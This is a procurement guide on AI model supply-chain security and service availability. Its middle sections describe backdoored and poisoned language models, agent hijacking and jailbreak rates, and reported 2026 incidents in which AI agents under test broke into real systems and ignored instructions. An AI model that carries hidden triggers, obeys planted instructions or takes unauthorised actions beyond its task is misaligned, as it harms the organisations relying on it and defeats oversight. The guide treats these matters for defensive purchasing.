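| Hash or signature on the weights | The buyer has the file that the developer published | Whether the published file was sound |
| File format and malware scan | Loading the file is unlikely to run hidden code | How the model will answer |
| AI bill of materials | The supplier has declared these components | Anything it left out, and what the model learned from its data |
| Outside evaluation | This version behaved this way on these tasks, with these settings | Other versions, other settings and rare inputs |
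| Limits on access | A misbehaving model can reach only certain systems | Whether it will misbehave |

### Whether the file is the one the developer published

A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a buyer can check for changes by comparing the hash of its downloaded copy with the one the developer published. This takes minutes, but it offers little protection if the hash comes from the same web page as the file, because an intruder who can replace one can replace the other. A digital signature is better because the developer creates it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with a matching public key obtained separately. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool that covers all of a model's files with one signature. This helps because a large model may arrive as dozens of files,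 including settings that affect its answers.

Neither method shows that the model behaves well. A developer that unknowingly trained the model on corrupted data would still sign it, and the signature would be valid.

The buyer also needs the hash of the copy it will run. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, tested a compressed copy of a Chinese model for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) because the developer seems to serve that copy to users. Compression stores each weight less precisely, so the hash changes and the answers may change too. An integrator that compresses a model should therefore hash, sign and test the result.

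Some model file formats can hold code as well as weights, and the code runs when someone loads the file. Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2025), warns that malicious files of this kind still get past the checks on popular sharing platforms. It recommends formats that cannot execute code, such as Safetensors, and says they rarely have significant downsides.

A customer of a hosted service can't do any of this itself. It can ask the supplier to record the hash of every version it serves and, if the service uses confidential computing, to include that hash in the attestation.

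### What an AI bill of materials lists

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software that make up an AI system. In May 2026 the G7 (2026) published the minimum elements it should contain. The guidance is voluntary, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests it could help organisations meet some of their duties under the EU AI Act. The G7 treats the list as an addition to the software bill of materials, so a buyer should ask for both. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) covers the software bill. Agencies from Australia, France, Germany, Japan and other countries signed CISA's document, but no British agency did. Britain took part in the G7 work, so a British buyer may prefer to cite the G7 guidance.

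Suppliers mostly use one of two formats to list an AI system's components. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added sections for AI models and datasets in version 3.0, in April 2024. It lists each dataset as a separate item and records which models a developer trained or tested on it, so a buyer that hears about a corrupted dataset can find every affected model. CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP, has covered models since version 1.5, in June 2023. It attaches a model card, which summarises the model's purpose, test results and known limits, and it can list known vulnerabilities in the same file. SPDX suits a buyer that mainly wants to trace data, and CycloneDX suits a security team that already tracks vulnerabilities.

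Whether the supplier fills in the fields matters more than which format it uses. A tender should also name the version of the format. The international standard for SPDX, ISO/IEC 5962:2021, predates SPDX's AI sections, so a supplier could comply with it without mentioning a dataset.

Even a complete list may reveal little about training data. NVIDIA's page for GLM-5.2 gives the size, collection method and labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed". The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, including the main web domains they copied from. Developers have until August 2027 to do this for models that were on the market before August 2025. Such a summary might name a website with millions of pages, any of which could be harmful.

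### Questions from the Australian and New Zealand guidance

The Australian guidance quoted above is the best ready-made source of questions for suppliers. It dates from October 2025, with an update in March 2026. Agencies in Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States put their names to it, and NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* is a near-identical New Zealand edition. It divides the supply chain into five parts:

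- **Data.** Where does the training data come from, and how does the supplier know that nobody has tampered with it? The agencies recommend holding outside data on an isolated system and testing it before use. This applies to the buyer too if it fine-tunes a model.
- **Models.** How does the supplier verify that a saved model is not compromised? The buyer should keep a register of the versions it has verified, tested and approved, and repeat the process for each new one.
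- **Software.** Which libraries does the system rely on? In 2024, attackers compromised a published AI library, and its users unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware.
- **Hardware.** Does the operator accept only signed drivers and firmware, and does it manage the machines over a separate network?
- **Third-party services.** How good are the supplier's own security practices, and who is responsible for what?

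The agencies wrote the guidance for developers as well as buyers, and they leave each organisation to decide which measures come first. Buyers can base that decision on the four tiers of use set out earlier. The guidance labels most of its risks with codes from NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a new draft of that taxonomy, focused on AI agents, with comments open until 18 December. Buyers who use the codes in a tender should state which edition they are using.

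### Data poisoning and hidden triggers

Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and some biases its answers on one subject. Defence buyers should worry most about poisoning that creates a hidden trigger, or backdoor. The model behaves normally until it receives a particular input, and then it behaves differently.

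Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Alexandra Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared in its input.

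A set of 250 poisoned documents was enough at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. A set of 100 did not work reliably. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

The result gives buyers less reason to take comfort from scale, but producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that does little harm. The experiment did not show that 250 documents would be enough to teach a model something subtler, such as writing code with a concealed flaw, or to affect today's much larger models. An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training data.

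### Why ordinary testing misses rare behaviour

If a model misbehaves on one request in a million, a buyer who runs 10,000 test cases has about a 99 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour, since (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.99. If all 10,000 cases pass, the buyer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, provided the test cases resemble real use.

That is evidence about ordinary errors but not about a trigger, because an attacker would choose one that nobody types by accident. A trigger of three words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 could be any of 125 trillion combinations.

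A model can behave differently on unusual inputs even when no attacker has tampered with it. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote vulnerable code in about 19 per cent of ordinary cases, and in about 27 per cent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had intended it. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English. A police unit that wants summaries of Mandarin messages should therefore test the model in Mandarin.

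For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and one method taught the models to hide it better. The Australian advice is that further fine-tuning can disrupt malicious changes. It may help, but given these results a buyer can't assume that it has worked.

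Detection works better for people who can look inside the model. Anthropic researchers later found that a simple classifier could nearly always detect, from these models' internal activity, when they were about to insert flaws. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner for hidden triggers and tested it on models with up to 14 billion weights. The scanner needs access to the weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an exercise in which three of four teams discovered a goal that Anthropic had secretly trained into a model. The team that failed could only send requests to the model, which is all that most customers of a hosted service can do.

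Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no practical test of its answers will find. No available test can therefore rule out behaviour that a capable developer has deliberately hidden, which answers the question that Judge Lin did not need to settle in the Anthropic case.

For the most serious uses, a buyer can run two models of different lineage and have staff investigate when their outputs disagree. The Australian guidance recommends a version of this but says it may be impractical for lower-risk work. Two models built on the same base model could have the same backdoor trigger, so the buyer should check their lineage first.

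### The CAISI evaluations of Chinese models

Outside evaluations can at least measure behaviour that tests can find. CAISI's public series on Chinese models began with NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* in September 2025. CAISI (2026) evaluated the company's DeepSeek V4 Pro in May. UK AISI joined CAISI for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

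| Models | Date | Design | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Comparison with four US models on 19 benchmarks | Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow planted instructions; with a common jailbreak, it answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for US models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Eight capability benchmarks and a censorship test in four languages | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1; heavy censorship in Chinese |
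| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Nine benchmarks, two of them not public | About eight months behind the best US models; cheaper than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Downloaded weights on CAISI's own cloud servers | None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded; the model refused none of ten tasks in developing cyberattacks |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | An exploit benchmark and a simulated company network | Reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, against 28.5 for the best US models |

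The table covers both jailbreaks and agent hijacking, which matter to different buyers. In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. In agent hijacking, as CAISI explains, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email or a website. In a simulation, hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Hijacking is the greater risk for a police force whose users are vetted officers, because a suspect could plant instructions in a document that ends up in the case file. Jailbreaks matter more for a chatbot that anyone can use.

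Evaluation findings can quickly become outdated. Nine months after the DeepSeek evaluation, GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese developer, resisted every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried. When CAISI used software to tailor attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 appeared to resist attacks for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones, though this test covered only one type of malicious task. A buyer should look for results on the version it is considering rather than judge it by its country of origin.

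Critics have objected to the politics of the series. In the DeepSeek announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", and the White House's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models in particular. Eric Hartford, who publishes modified versions of open models, argued that October that CAISI had presented ordinary weaknesses as a security threat without evidence of malicious code or secret data transmission. His objection has some merit, because poor resistance to jailbreaks is a defect but doesn't indicate sabotage. The propaganda test also covers only Chinese government narratives, so a European buyer worried about American ones would have to write its own test.

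Another objection is that in the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, the American models ran with the filters their developers add to the public service, while the Chinese model ran as bare weights. CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's own hosted service might have produced different results. The different setups make the test unfair as a comparison of products, but it is the right test for a buyer that plans to download the weights.

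Private benchmarks help show whether a model does well only on tests its developer selected, although outsiders can't reproduce the results. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, whereas CAISI's put it level with one about eight months old. CAISI had fixed its list of benchmarks in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's results to check its set-up. It also published a cost comparison that mostly favoured DeepSeek, after reporting in 2025 that an American model was 35 per cent cheaper. CAISI's measurements therefore deserve more trust than the press statement, but none of these evaluations tested for hidden triggers.

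### Foreign weights on the buyer's own computers

Some buyers will still want a Chinese model because it is the strongest they can run themselves. If no legal ban applies, they have good arguments. Self-hosting protects them from foreign disclosure and withdrawal, prevents silent updates, and lets them use detection methods that need access to the weights. They also give up less capability than they once would have. In July 2026, UK AISI put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading models on cyber tasks.

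Foreign open-weight models may do work that domestic services refuse. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model repository Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to deal with a breach after American models refused to help. A security team that expects to analyse malware during an attack should check beforehand whether its usual model will do it.

*Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, describes Chinese AI as a serious and growing threat to US national security and counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. Its argument concerns the country as a whole, and a waterworks running one copy of a model bears only part of that risk.

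Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, though CAISI had also found that GLM-5.2 would help to develop cyberattacks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing with selected security partners. Once it released them, it could no longer control what people did with them. A buyer that self-hosts has to supply its own filters and watch for reported flaws, because the developer can't fix the buyer's copy.

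Whether to use a model that might contain a hidden trigger should depend mainly on how its output will be used. Running the model on a disconnected computer prevents it from sending data out, but not from giving a wrong answer. If the model transcribes interviews and somebody checks each transcript against the recording, the remaining risk is small. The risk is much larger if the model writes software for a substation controller, because a reviewer may miss one deliberate flaw in thousands of lines. No test can prove that any model, including an American or French one, is free of triggers. Models differ in who had the opportunity and motive to plant one, and in whether the buyer could hold the developer to account.

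### Harm without an attacker

A model can also cause harm while pursuing the task it was given, and early signs of this may appear in evaluations. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Older frameworks had no heading for this problem. (The document uses "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.) An agent is a model connected to tools that let it act, for example by running programs or sending messages. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator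 nor an attacker directed the action, so hijacking and hidden triggers do not count.

The main examples of unsafe model conduct come from security tests in 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during testing, including Hugging Face's. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and reported three incidents on 30 July. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that one Claude model got into a production database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and *The Indian Express* reported in August and September.

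Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, which the first search had missed, and explains the common cause. An outside partner had built all four tests and told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

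The configuration error let the models out but does not explain why they kept going. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames its operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models discounted evidence that the systems around them were real. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

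In a separate test by UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so better isolation alone would not have solved the problem.

The developers had told these models to attack computers and had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. A model that drafts maintenance schedules is much less likely to break into a company's systems. But the same disregard for warning signs could lead an agent to delete records to clear an error message, and filters for cyberattacks may not stop it.

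In October 2026, METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals or conduct their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing material withheld from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

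METR has seen more of this evidence than any buyer will. METR (2026) had also reviewed a different section of Anthropic's February report and expected the company to revise the public text afterwards, so outside review can lead to corrections. Buyers have two reasons for caution. Reassurance based on a model's limited capabilities weakens with each stronger model, and a model with a low risk of causing a catastrophe may still pose a considerable risk of ruining an evidence database.

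### Permissions, credentials and network access

An agent can only use the access it has, whether an attacker has hijacked it or it is reckless. A buyer can therefore limit the damage by restricting that access, without knowing which problem to expect. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy them. The table adapts the practices for a buyer. The suggested tests in the last column do not come from the agencies.

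| Access | What to grant | Test before going live |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | A separate account for the agent, limited to the records its task requires | Log in as the agent and try to open a record it should not see |
| Credentials | Keys that expire when the task ends | Search every folder the agent can read for stored passwords |
| Network | A short list of permitted addresses, reached through a monitored gateway | Try to reach an unlisted address from the agent's own environment |
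| Actions | Reading and drafting alone; a person approves anything sent, deleted, paid for or switched | Request a forbidden action and confirm that the system blocks it |
| Shutdown | A control that stops the agent and cancels its keys | Time how long the night shift takes to use it |

The network test has the clearest support from the 2026 incidents. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, and apparently nobody had confirmed this by trying to connect. Written instructions are still useful, and the agencies recommend stating the scope and limits of each task, but the network itself has to enforce them. The agencies also advise operators to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit configuration errors. An agent looking for a way to finish its job may use an open port that a human employee would never notice.

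When an AI system's account has too much access, the reason is usually convenience. If a police force lets its case-file assistant use each officer's login, the assistant can open everything the officer can, perhaps including informants' details that have nothing to do with the case. A grid operator can let an agent read copies of maintenance logs and propose a switching plan without connecting it to the operational technology that carries out the plan. An engineer then enters the approved steps.

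Human approval works only if operators get few enough requests to read each one. An operator who receives 200 in a shift will soon approve them without reading. The buyer should therefore reserve approval for actions that are hard to reverse, and block the rest or allow them within fixed limits. Logs should go to a system that the agent can't alter.

The agencies recommend running each task, where possible, in a fresh environment that the operator discards afterwards, so that an agent can't leave programs or stolen keys behind for later. They also recommend restricting communication between agents to intended channels. A buyer with several agents should map these channels, because an agent without internet access might reach the internet through another agent that has it.

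When the gateway blocks an unexpected connection, staff should record it as a near miss. They should stop the agent, save the logs, and find out whether the cause was a badly written task, a planted instruction or the model's own behaviour. The agencies advise verifying and strengthening the containment before the agent resumes work. Staff should repeat the access tests for each new model version, since a stronger model may exploit a gap that its predecessor missed.

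## Setting an uptime requirement and testing suppliers against it

A model can pass all the earlier checks and still be unavailable when staff need it. To test availability, the buyer starts with the maximum tolerable downtime for each use, converts it into a required uptime percentage, and compares that with the uptime suppliers have delivered.

### From tolerable downtime to a percentage

Maximum tolerable downtime limits a single interruption, whereas an availability figure limits the total over a period. To convert one into the other, the buyer has to decide how many interruptions of the maximum length it could tolerate in a year of 8,760 hours:

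required availability = 1 − (interruptions per year × maximum tolerable downtime in hours) ÷ 8,760

The table applies this to the four tiers of use. Like the time limits, the numbers of interruptions are working values.

| Tier | Maximum tolerable downtime | Interruptions of that length per year | Required availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | 4 | 99.99% |
| 2 | 4 hours | 2 | 99.91% |
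| 3 | 3 days | 1 | 99.18% |
| 4 | 2 weeks | 1 | 96.16% |

A tender should state both the uptime percentage and the longest outage the buyer can tolerate. A service at 99.91 per cent may be down for almost eight hours a year. If those hours all fall on one day, a tier 2 task goes without the service for twice as long as the buyer can tolerate.

Engineers calculate availability from two averages, the mean time between failures (MTBF) and the mean time to repair (MTTR):

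availability = MTBF ÷ (MTBF + MTTR)

MTBF here means the average running time from the end of one failure to the start of the next. A service that runs for 90 hours between failures and takes half an hour to repair has an availability of 90 ÷ 90.5, or 99.45 per cent. A service that runs for 720 hours between failures and takes four hours to repair has the same availability. Staff sorting intelligence reports would prefer the short, frequent failures, because an average repair of four hours means some repairs take longer than their limit. A grid operator whose overnight forecast has to start again after any break would prefer the longer, rarer failures.

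Xiaoyu Chu and colleagues studied the outage records of eight public language-model services in 2025 and found that ChatGPT failed less often than Claude but took longer to recover. The buyer should ask each bidder for its average time between failures, its average recovery time and its longest outage of the past year.

### Multiplying the components

A task usually needs several components at once. If they fail independently, the availability of the whole chain is the product of the components' availabilities. Suppose the police force's report-writing software uses a model interface with 99.46 per cent availability, and that the gateway, the vendor's own software and the case-record database each manage 99.9 per cent:

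0.9946 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.9916

The officers have a working service 99.16 per cent of the time and lose about 73 hours a year, although three of the four components had excellent availability figures. The model interface alone accounts for about 47 of those hours. If the other components failed only while the model was already down, the total would stay at 47 hours, so the true figure lies between 47 and 73.

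When the force multiplies uptime figures together, it should include its own network and login system, which suppliers' figures leave out. It should not add separate figures for the chips, data centre and cloud on its dependency list, because the model interface's uptime figure already reflects their failures.

By the same rule, four equally reliable components would each need to be available about 99.98 per cent of the time for the chain to reach 99.91 per cent. With the model at 99.46 per cent, money spent only on improving the gateway and database would be wasted, because the chain would miss the tier 2 requirement even if both were perfect. The force would need a more reliable model service or a fallback that takes over within four hours.

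### What suppliers publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish availability for a rolling window of about 90 days. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) gives the Claude figure below for late April 2026 and calls that level of availability substandard for an enterprise service. The June and August figures come from Anthropic (2026) and Anthropic (2026) respectively, and those for December to March come from OpenAI (2026). Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected both companies' figures on 4 September.

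| Service | December to March | Late April | 10 June | 26 August | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | – | 99.05% | 99.17% | 99.46% | 99.5% |
| claude.ai | – | – | 98.82% | 99.36% | 99.4% |
| Claude for Government | – | – | 99.92% | 100% | – |
| OpenAI APIs | 99.99% | – | – | – | 99.94% |
| ChatGPT | 99.91% | – | – | – | 99.64% |
| OpenAI's FedRAMP service | 100% | – | – | – | – |

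The Claude API lost about 20 hours of uptime in the 90-day April window and about 11 hours in the September one. OpenAI's APIs lost a little over an hour in the September window. On these figures, the Claude API would meet the tier 3 requirement but not tier 2, and OpenAI's APIs would only just meet tier 2, before the buyer multiplies in the availability of any other component.

### Why the percentages are hard to compare

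Anthropic and OpenAI calculate uptime differently. Anthropic's status page runs on Atlassian's Statuspage software, as Anthropic's *Uptime History* (2026) shows. According to Atlassian's *Display historical uptime of components*, a major outage counts fully as downtime, a partial outage counts at 30 per cent, and degraded performance and maintenance don't count at all. OpenAI uses software from incident.io. According to incident.io's *Uptime calculation*, partial outages count fully as downtime, degraded performance counts as uptime, and a group of components is up only when all of them are.

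The supplier also chooses the label for each fault. From 3 to 16 November 2026, Anthropic logged three faults affecting the Claude API. They lasted 236 minutes in total, if the longest is counted from its first notice to its last. Their labels aren't in the written log, but the choice of labels could change the uptime figure for those two weeks by more than a percentage point.

| If the supplier labels all three | Atlassian's formula | incident.io's formula |
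|---|---|---|
| Major or full outage | 98.83% | 98.83% |
| Partial outage | 99.65% | 98.83% |
| Degraded performance | 100% | 100% |

OpenAI's formula is stricter than Anthropic's, so it doesn't explain OpenAI's lead. The way OpenAI labels incidents might explain some of it. On 3 September, OpenAI logged elevated errors affecting four components of its coding tool, Codex, yet Notebookcheck found Codex at 100 per cent the next day. In February, OpenAI's *Elevated Error Rate for ChatGPT Conversations for Business and Enterprise Customers* (2026) described a 36-minute fault as degraded performance, which doesn't lower the published uptime percentage.

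Published availability figures are also averages over all customers and models, so they can differ from what a particular buyer experiences. OpenAI warns that an individual customer's availability may vary with its subscription tier and with the models and features it uses. The clearest example is Anthropic's August figure of 99.46 per cent for its API, which covers a 90-day window that includes all 19 or so days of Claude Fable 5's suspension under the US export order. A buyer that depended on Fable 5 had an availability below 80 per cent over the same period.

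Suppliers' reports can also arrive late. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, which tracks user complaints, recorded a 24-minute ChatGPT outage on the night of 20 August. OpenAI acknowledged it 39 minutes after the complaints began. On 14 August, a certificate fault kept some users from reaching Anthropic's status page. Atlassian's software lets suppliers correct past entries, which is reasonable when somebody has forgotten to close an incident, but Atlassian also recommends the uptime display as a "sales tool".

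Independent trackers are no substitute, because they use their own counting rules. APIStatus.watch's *Is Claude Down?* (2026) gave Claude 85.33 per cent for the 90 days to 23 October, which would mean 13 days without service. But the tracker's incident list includes an entry of more than six days for errors on the developers' console, which may not have stopped anyone from using the models.

Government services appear to do better than commercial ones, but the evidence is limited. Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026) lists Claude for Government among the services affected by a 78-minute outage on 28 April. The period covered by the June uptime figure of 99.92 per cent included that outage, but the period for the August figure of 100 per cent did not, so the rise doesn't by itself indicate an improvement. The outage also shows that a separate government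 service can fail at the same time as the commercial one.

OpenAI's figure of 100 per cent uptime for its FedRAMP service predates a problem that lasted several days. OpenAI's *FedRAMP workspaces and API orgs have degraded performance* (2026) reported elevated errors from 15 June, and Pulsetic's *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #4649* (2026) shows that the company was still investigating on 18 June. Those three days of degraded performance do not lower the uptime percentage. Pingoru's *Elevated errors with GPT-5.6 Instant in FedRAMP workspaces* (2026) records another such fault on 7 October, and Prismix's *Elevated FedRAMP API error rates for Astra and Sol* (2026) records one on 21 October. A federal buyer should ask for the incident log as well as the percentage.

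### What causes the failures and how long they last

Two studies from inside Microsoft explain the causes of incidents better than any status page. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers all 156 high-severity incidents on one of the company's platforms for running models between April and June 2025. Five engineers sorted the incidents by cause, and when 31 of them were labelled a second time, the labels matched in about 90 per cent of cases.

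About 60 per cent of the incidents began in the inference engine, the software that loads the weights and runs each request. Most of those were timeouts or shortages of memory and processing power. Infrastructure problems such as faulty machines caused about 20 per cent, wrong model settings 16 per cent and operational mistakes 4 per cent. Only six incidents affected more than one endpoint (an address at which a model answers requests), so a second endpoint would have helped in most cases.

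The repair times are harder to reconcile with a four-hour limit. In April, a quarter of the incidents took more than about 32 hours to mitigate, and in May a quarter took more than about 49. These figures are not outage lengths, because the service may have worked for most customers during that time. They also come from one company over three months. But they are a reason to distrust a bid that gives an average repair time without the slowest cases.

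*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period, June 2020 to February 2024, and compared Microsoft's generative AI incidents with an equal number from its other cloud services. People, rather than automatic monitors, first reported 38.3 per cent of the AI incidents, against 13.7 per cent of the others. Engineers took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate the AI incidents, though Microsoft published only relative times. Among the high-severity AI incidents, 14.5 per cent involved invalid answers that arrived without an error message, which an ordinary uptime monitor would have counted as successes.

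Nearly half of the AI services in that study were still in development or preview, so monitoring has probably improved since. By mid-2025, automatic systems caught about 74 per cent of the severe incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues examined. They also found that faults on endpoints with little traffic could go unnoticed for longer. This matters to defence and police buyers because a dedicated government service has fewer users to trigger an alert.

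### Shortages without an outage

A service can reject the buyer's requests while the supplier's status page shows it running normally. Most suppliers set rate limits, which cap the number of requests or the amount of text a customer may send per minute. Suppose an emergency control room has a limit of 60 requests a minute and normally sends 20. A storm raises this to 90 for an hour. If the software queues the excess, 1,800 requests are waiting by the end of the hour, and the last of them waits 30 minutes, twice the tier 1 limit.

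A higher limit helps only if the supplier has spare computing power when demand peaks. On 10 November, the day after it announced Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic logged four minutes of "overloaded" errors on that model. IsDown (2026) lists an OpenAI incident in June in which Codex users saw a message that their chosen model was at capacity, and another that disrupted service for Free and Go users. Ranganathan and colleagues describe bursts of traffic that saturated Microsoft's machines, after which engineers capped the number of waiting requests and throttled individual customers. The engineers also gave some high-priority customers separate endpoints.

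Throttling is a sensible way to protect a supplier's other customers, but it can affect the customer with the emergency. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which one user's requests overloaded a service until engineers limited that user's rate. Unless somebody has warned the supplier, a surge in requests from a police force in the first hour of a riot may look much like a software fault.

The buyer should ask whether its rate limit is guaranteed capacity or only a maximum, which customers the supplier serves first when capacity runs short, and whom to phone for a temporary increase at night. Amazon and Microsoft sell reserved capacity, often called provisioned throughput, which is worth considering for tiers 1 and 2. The buyer should check whether the reservation still holds if the data centre fails, because Ranganathan and colleagues found that a shortage of spare processors limited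 how quickly Microsoft could move work off faulty machines.

Spending limits can have the same effect as rate limits. According to Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026), Anthropic reported on 7 October that it had wrongly paused some organisations for reaching their spending limits and refused their requests. Even a limit that works correctly may stop the service during a crisis, when use is highest. For critical tasks, an alert to the finance department is safer than an automatic stop.

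### What a service-level agreement measures

In a service-level agreement, the supplier promises a level of performance and states what it will pay if it falls short, usually as a credit against the next bill. Atlassian, for example, credits 5 per cent of the monthly fee for its enterprise software if uptime falls below 99.95 per cent, 10 per cent below 99.9, 25 per cent below 99 and 50 per cent below 95. Microsoft and Amazon also use tiered credits for their cloud AI services.

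These credits are small compared with the harm from an outage. If a force pays £20,000 a month and loses the service for seven hours, uptime for a 30-day month is 99.03 per cent and the credit on Atlassian's scale is £2,000. The promised percentage is better read as the point at which the supplier starts giving discounts than as a forecast. A supplier that regularly delivers 99.5 per cent can keep promising 99.9 if the credits cost less than the repairs.

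When uptime is measured by calendar month, a supplier can also avoid a breach because an outage happens to span two months. A 40-minute outage in the middle of a 30-day month breaches a promise of 99.95 per cent uptime. If the same outage begins 20 minutes before midnight on the last day, each month loses 20 minutes, so both stay just above 99.95 per cent and the supplier owes nothing.

The exclusions in an agreement matter more than its headline uptime figure. Agreements commonly leave out planned maintenance, preview features, faults outside the supplier's control and errors the customer caused. The last exclusion needs care with AI services. Error codes beginning with 4 formally mean that the customer's request was at fault, but they include 408, for a request that timed out, and 429, for one that exceeded a rate limit. An agreement that excludes every code beginning with 4 would not have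 counted 26 of the 156 severe incidents, or a sixth, in Ranganathan and colleagues' data.

For most AI uses, the best measure of availability is the share of valid requests that get a correctly formed answer within a time limit. Microsoft's platform used a similar measure, the percentage of valid requests that succeeded. This kind of measure counts failed requests even when there is no outage. In February 2025, 2.72 per cent of one Microsoft customer's requests timed out. The rate fell to 0.47 per cent after engineers changed how the service handled long-running requests. However, a request-based measure can hide a failure at night, when few requests arrive, so buyers with staff on duty around the clock should also ask for a time-based figure.

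### Measuring before award

The buyer can avoid many of these problems by measuring the service itself during the tender. In Britain and the EU, the buyer should describe the test in the tender documents and run it the same way for every bidder, so a losing supplier has no grounds to complain of unequal treatment.

1. **Test the whole chain.** Send requests from the buyer's own network, through the gateway and the vendor's software, using the region, account type and model version in the bid. Use invented case notes, not real ones.
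2. **Define success beforehand.** For a dispatcher's summary, this might be a complete answer in the right format within ten seconds. Refusals, timeouts and rate-limit errors all count as failures.
3. **Send a request every minute.** A test every five minutes could miss a four-minute fault like the one on 10 November. Record the time, the error code and the seconds taken.
4. **Run it for at least six weeks.** Chu and colleagues found that failures follow a weekly pattern, so a few quiet days would flatter the supplier. Include the release of a new model if possible.
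5. **Try the peak load.** Agree a time with the supplier, then send requests at the rate expected in the worst storm or public-order incident on record. Choose the supplier's busy hours, which for an American company may be a European afternoon.
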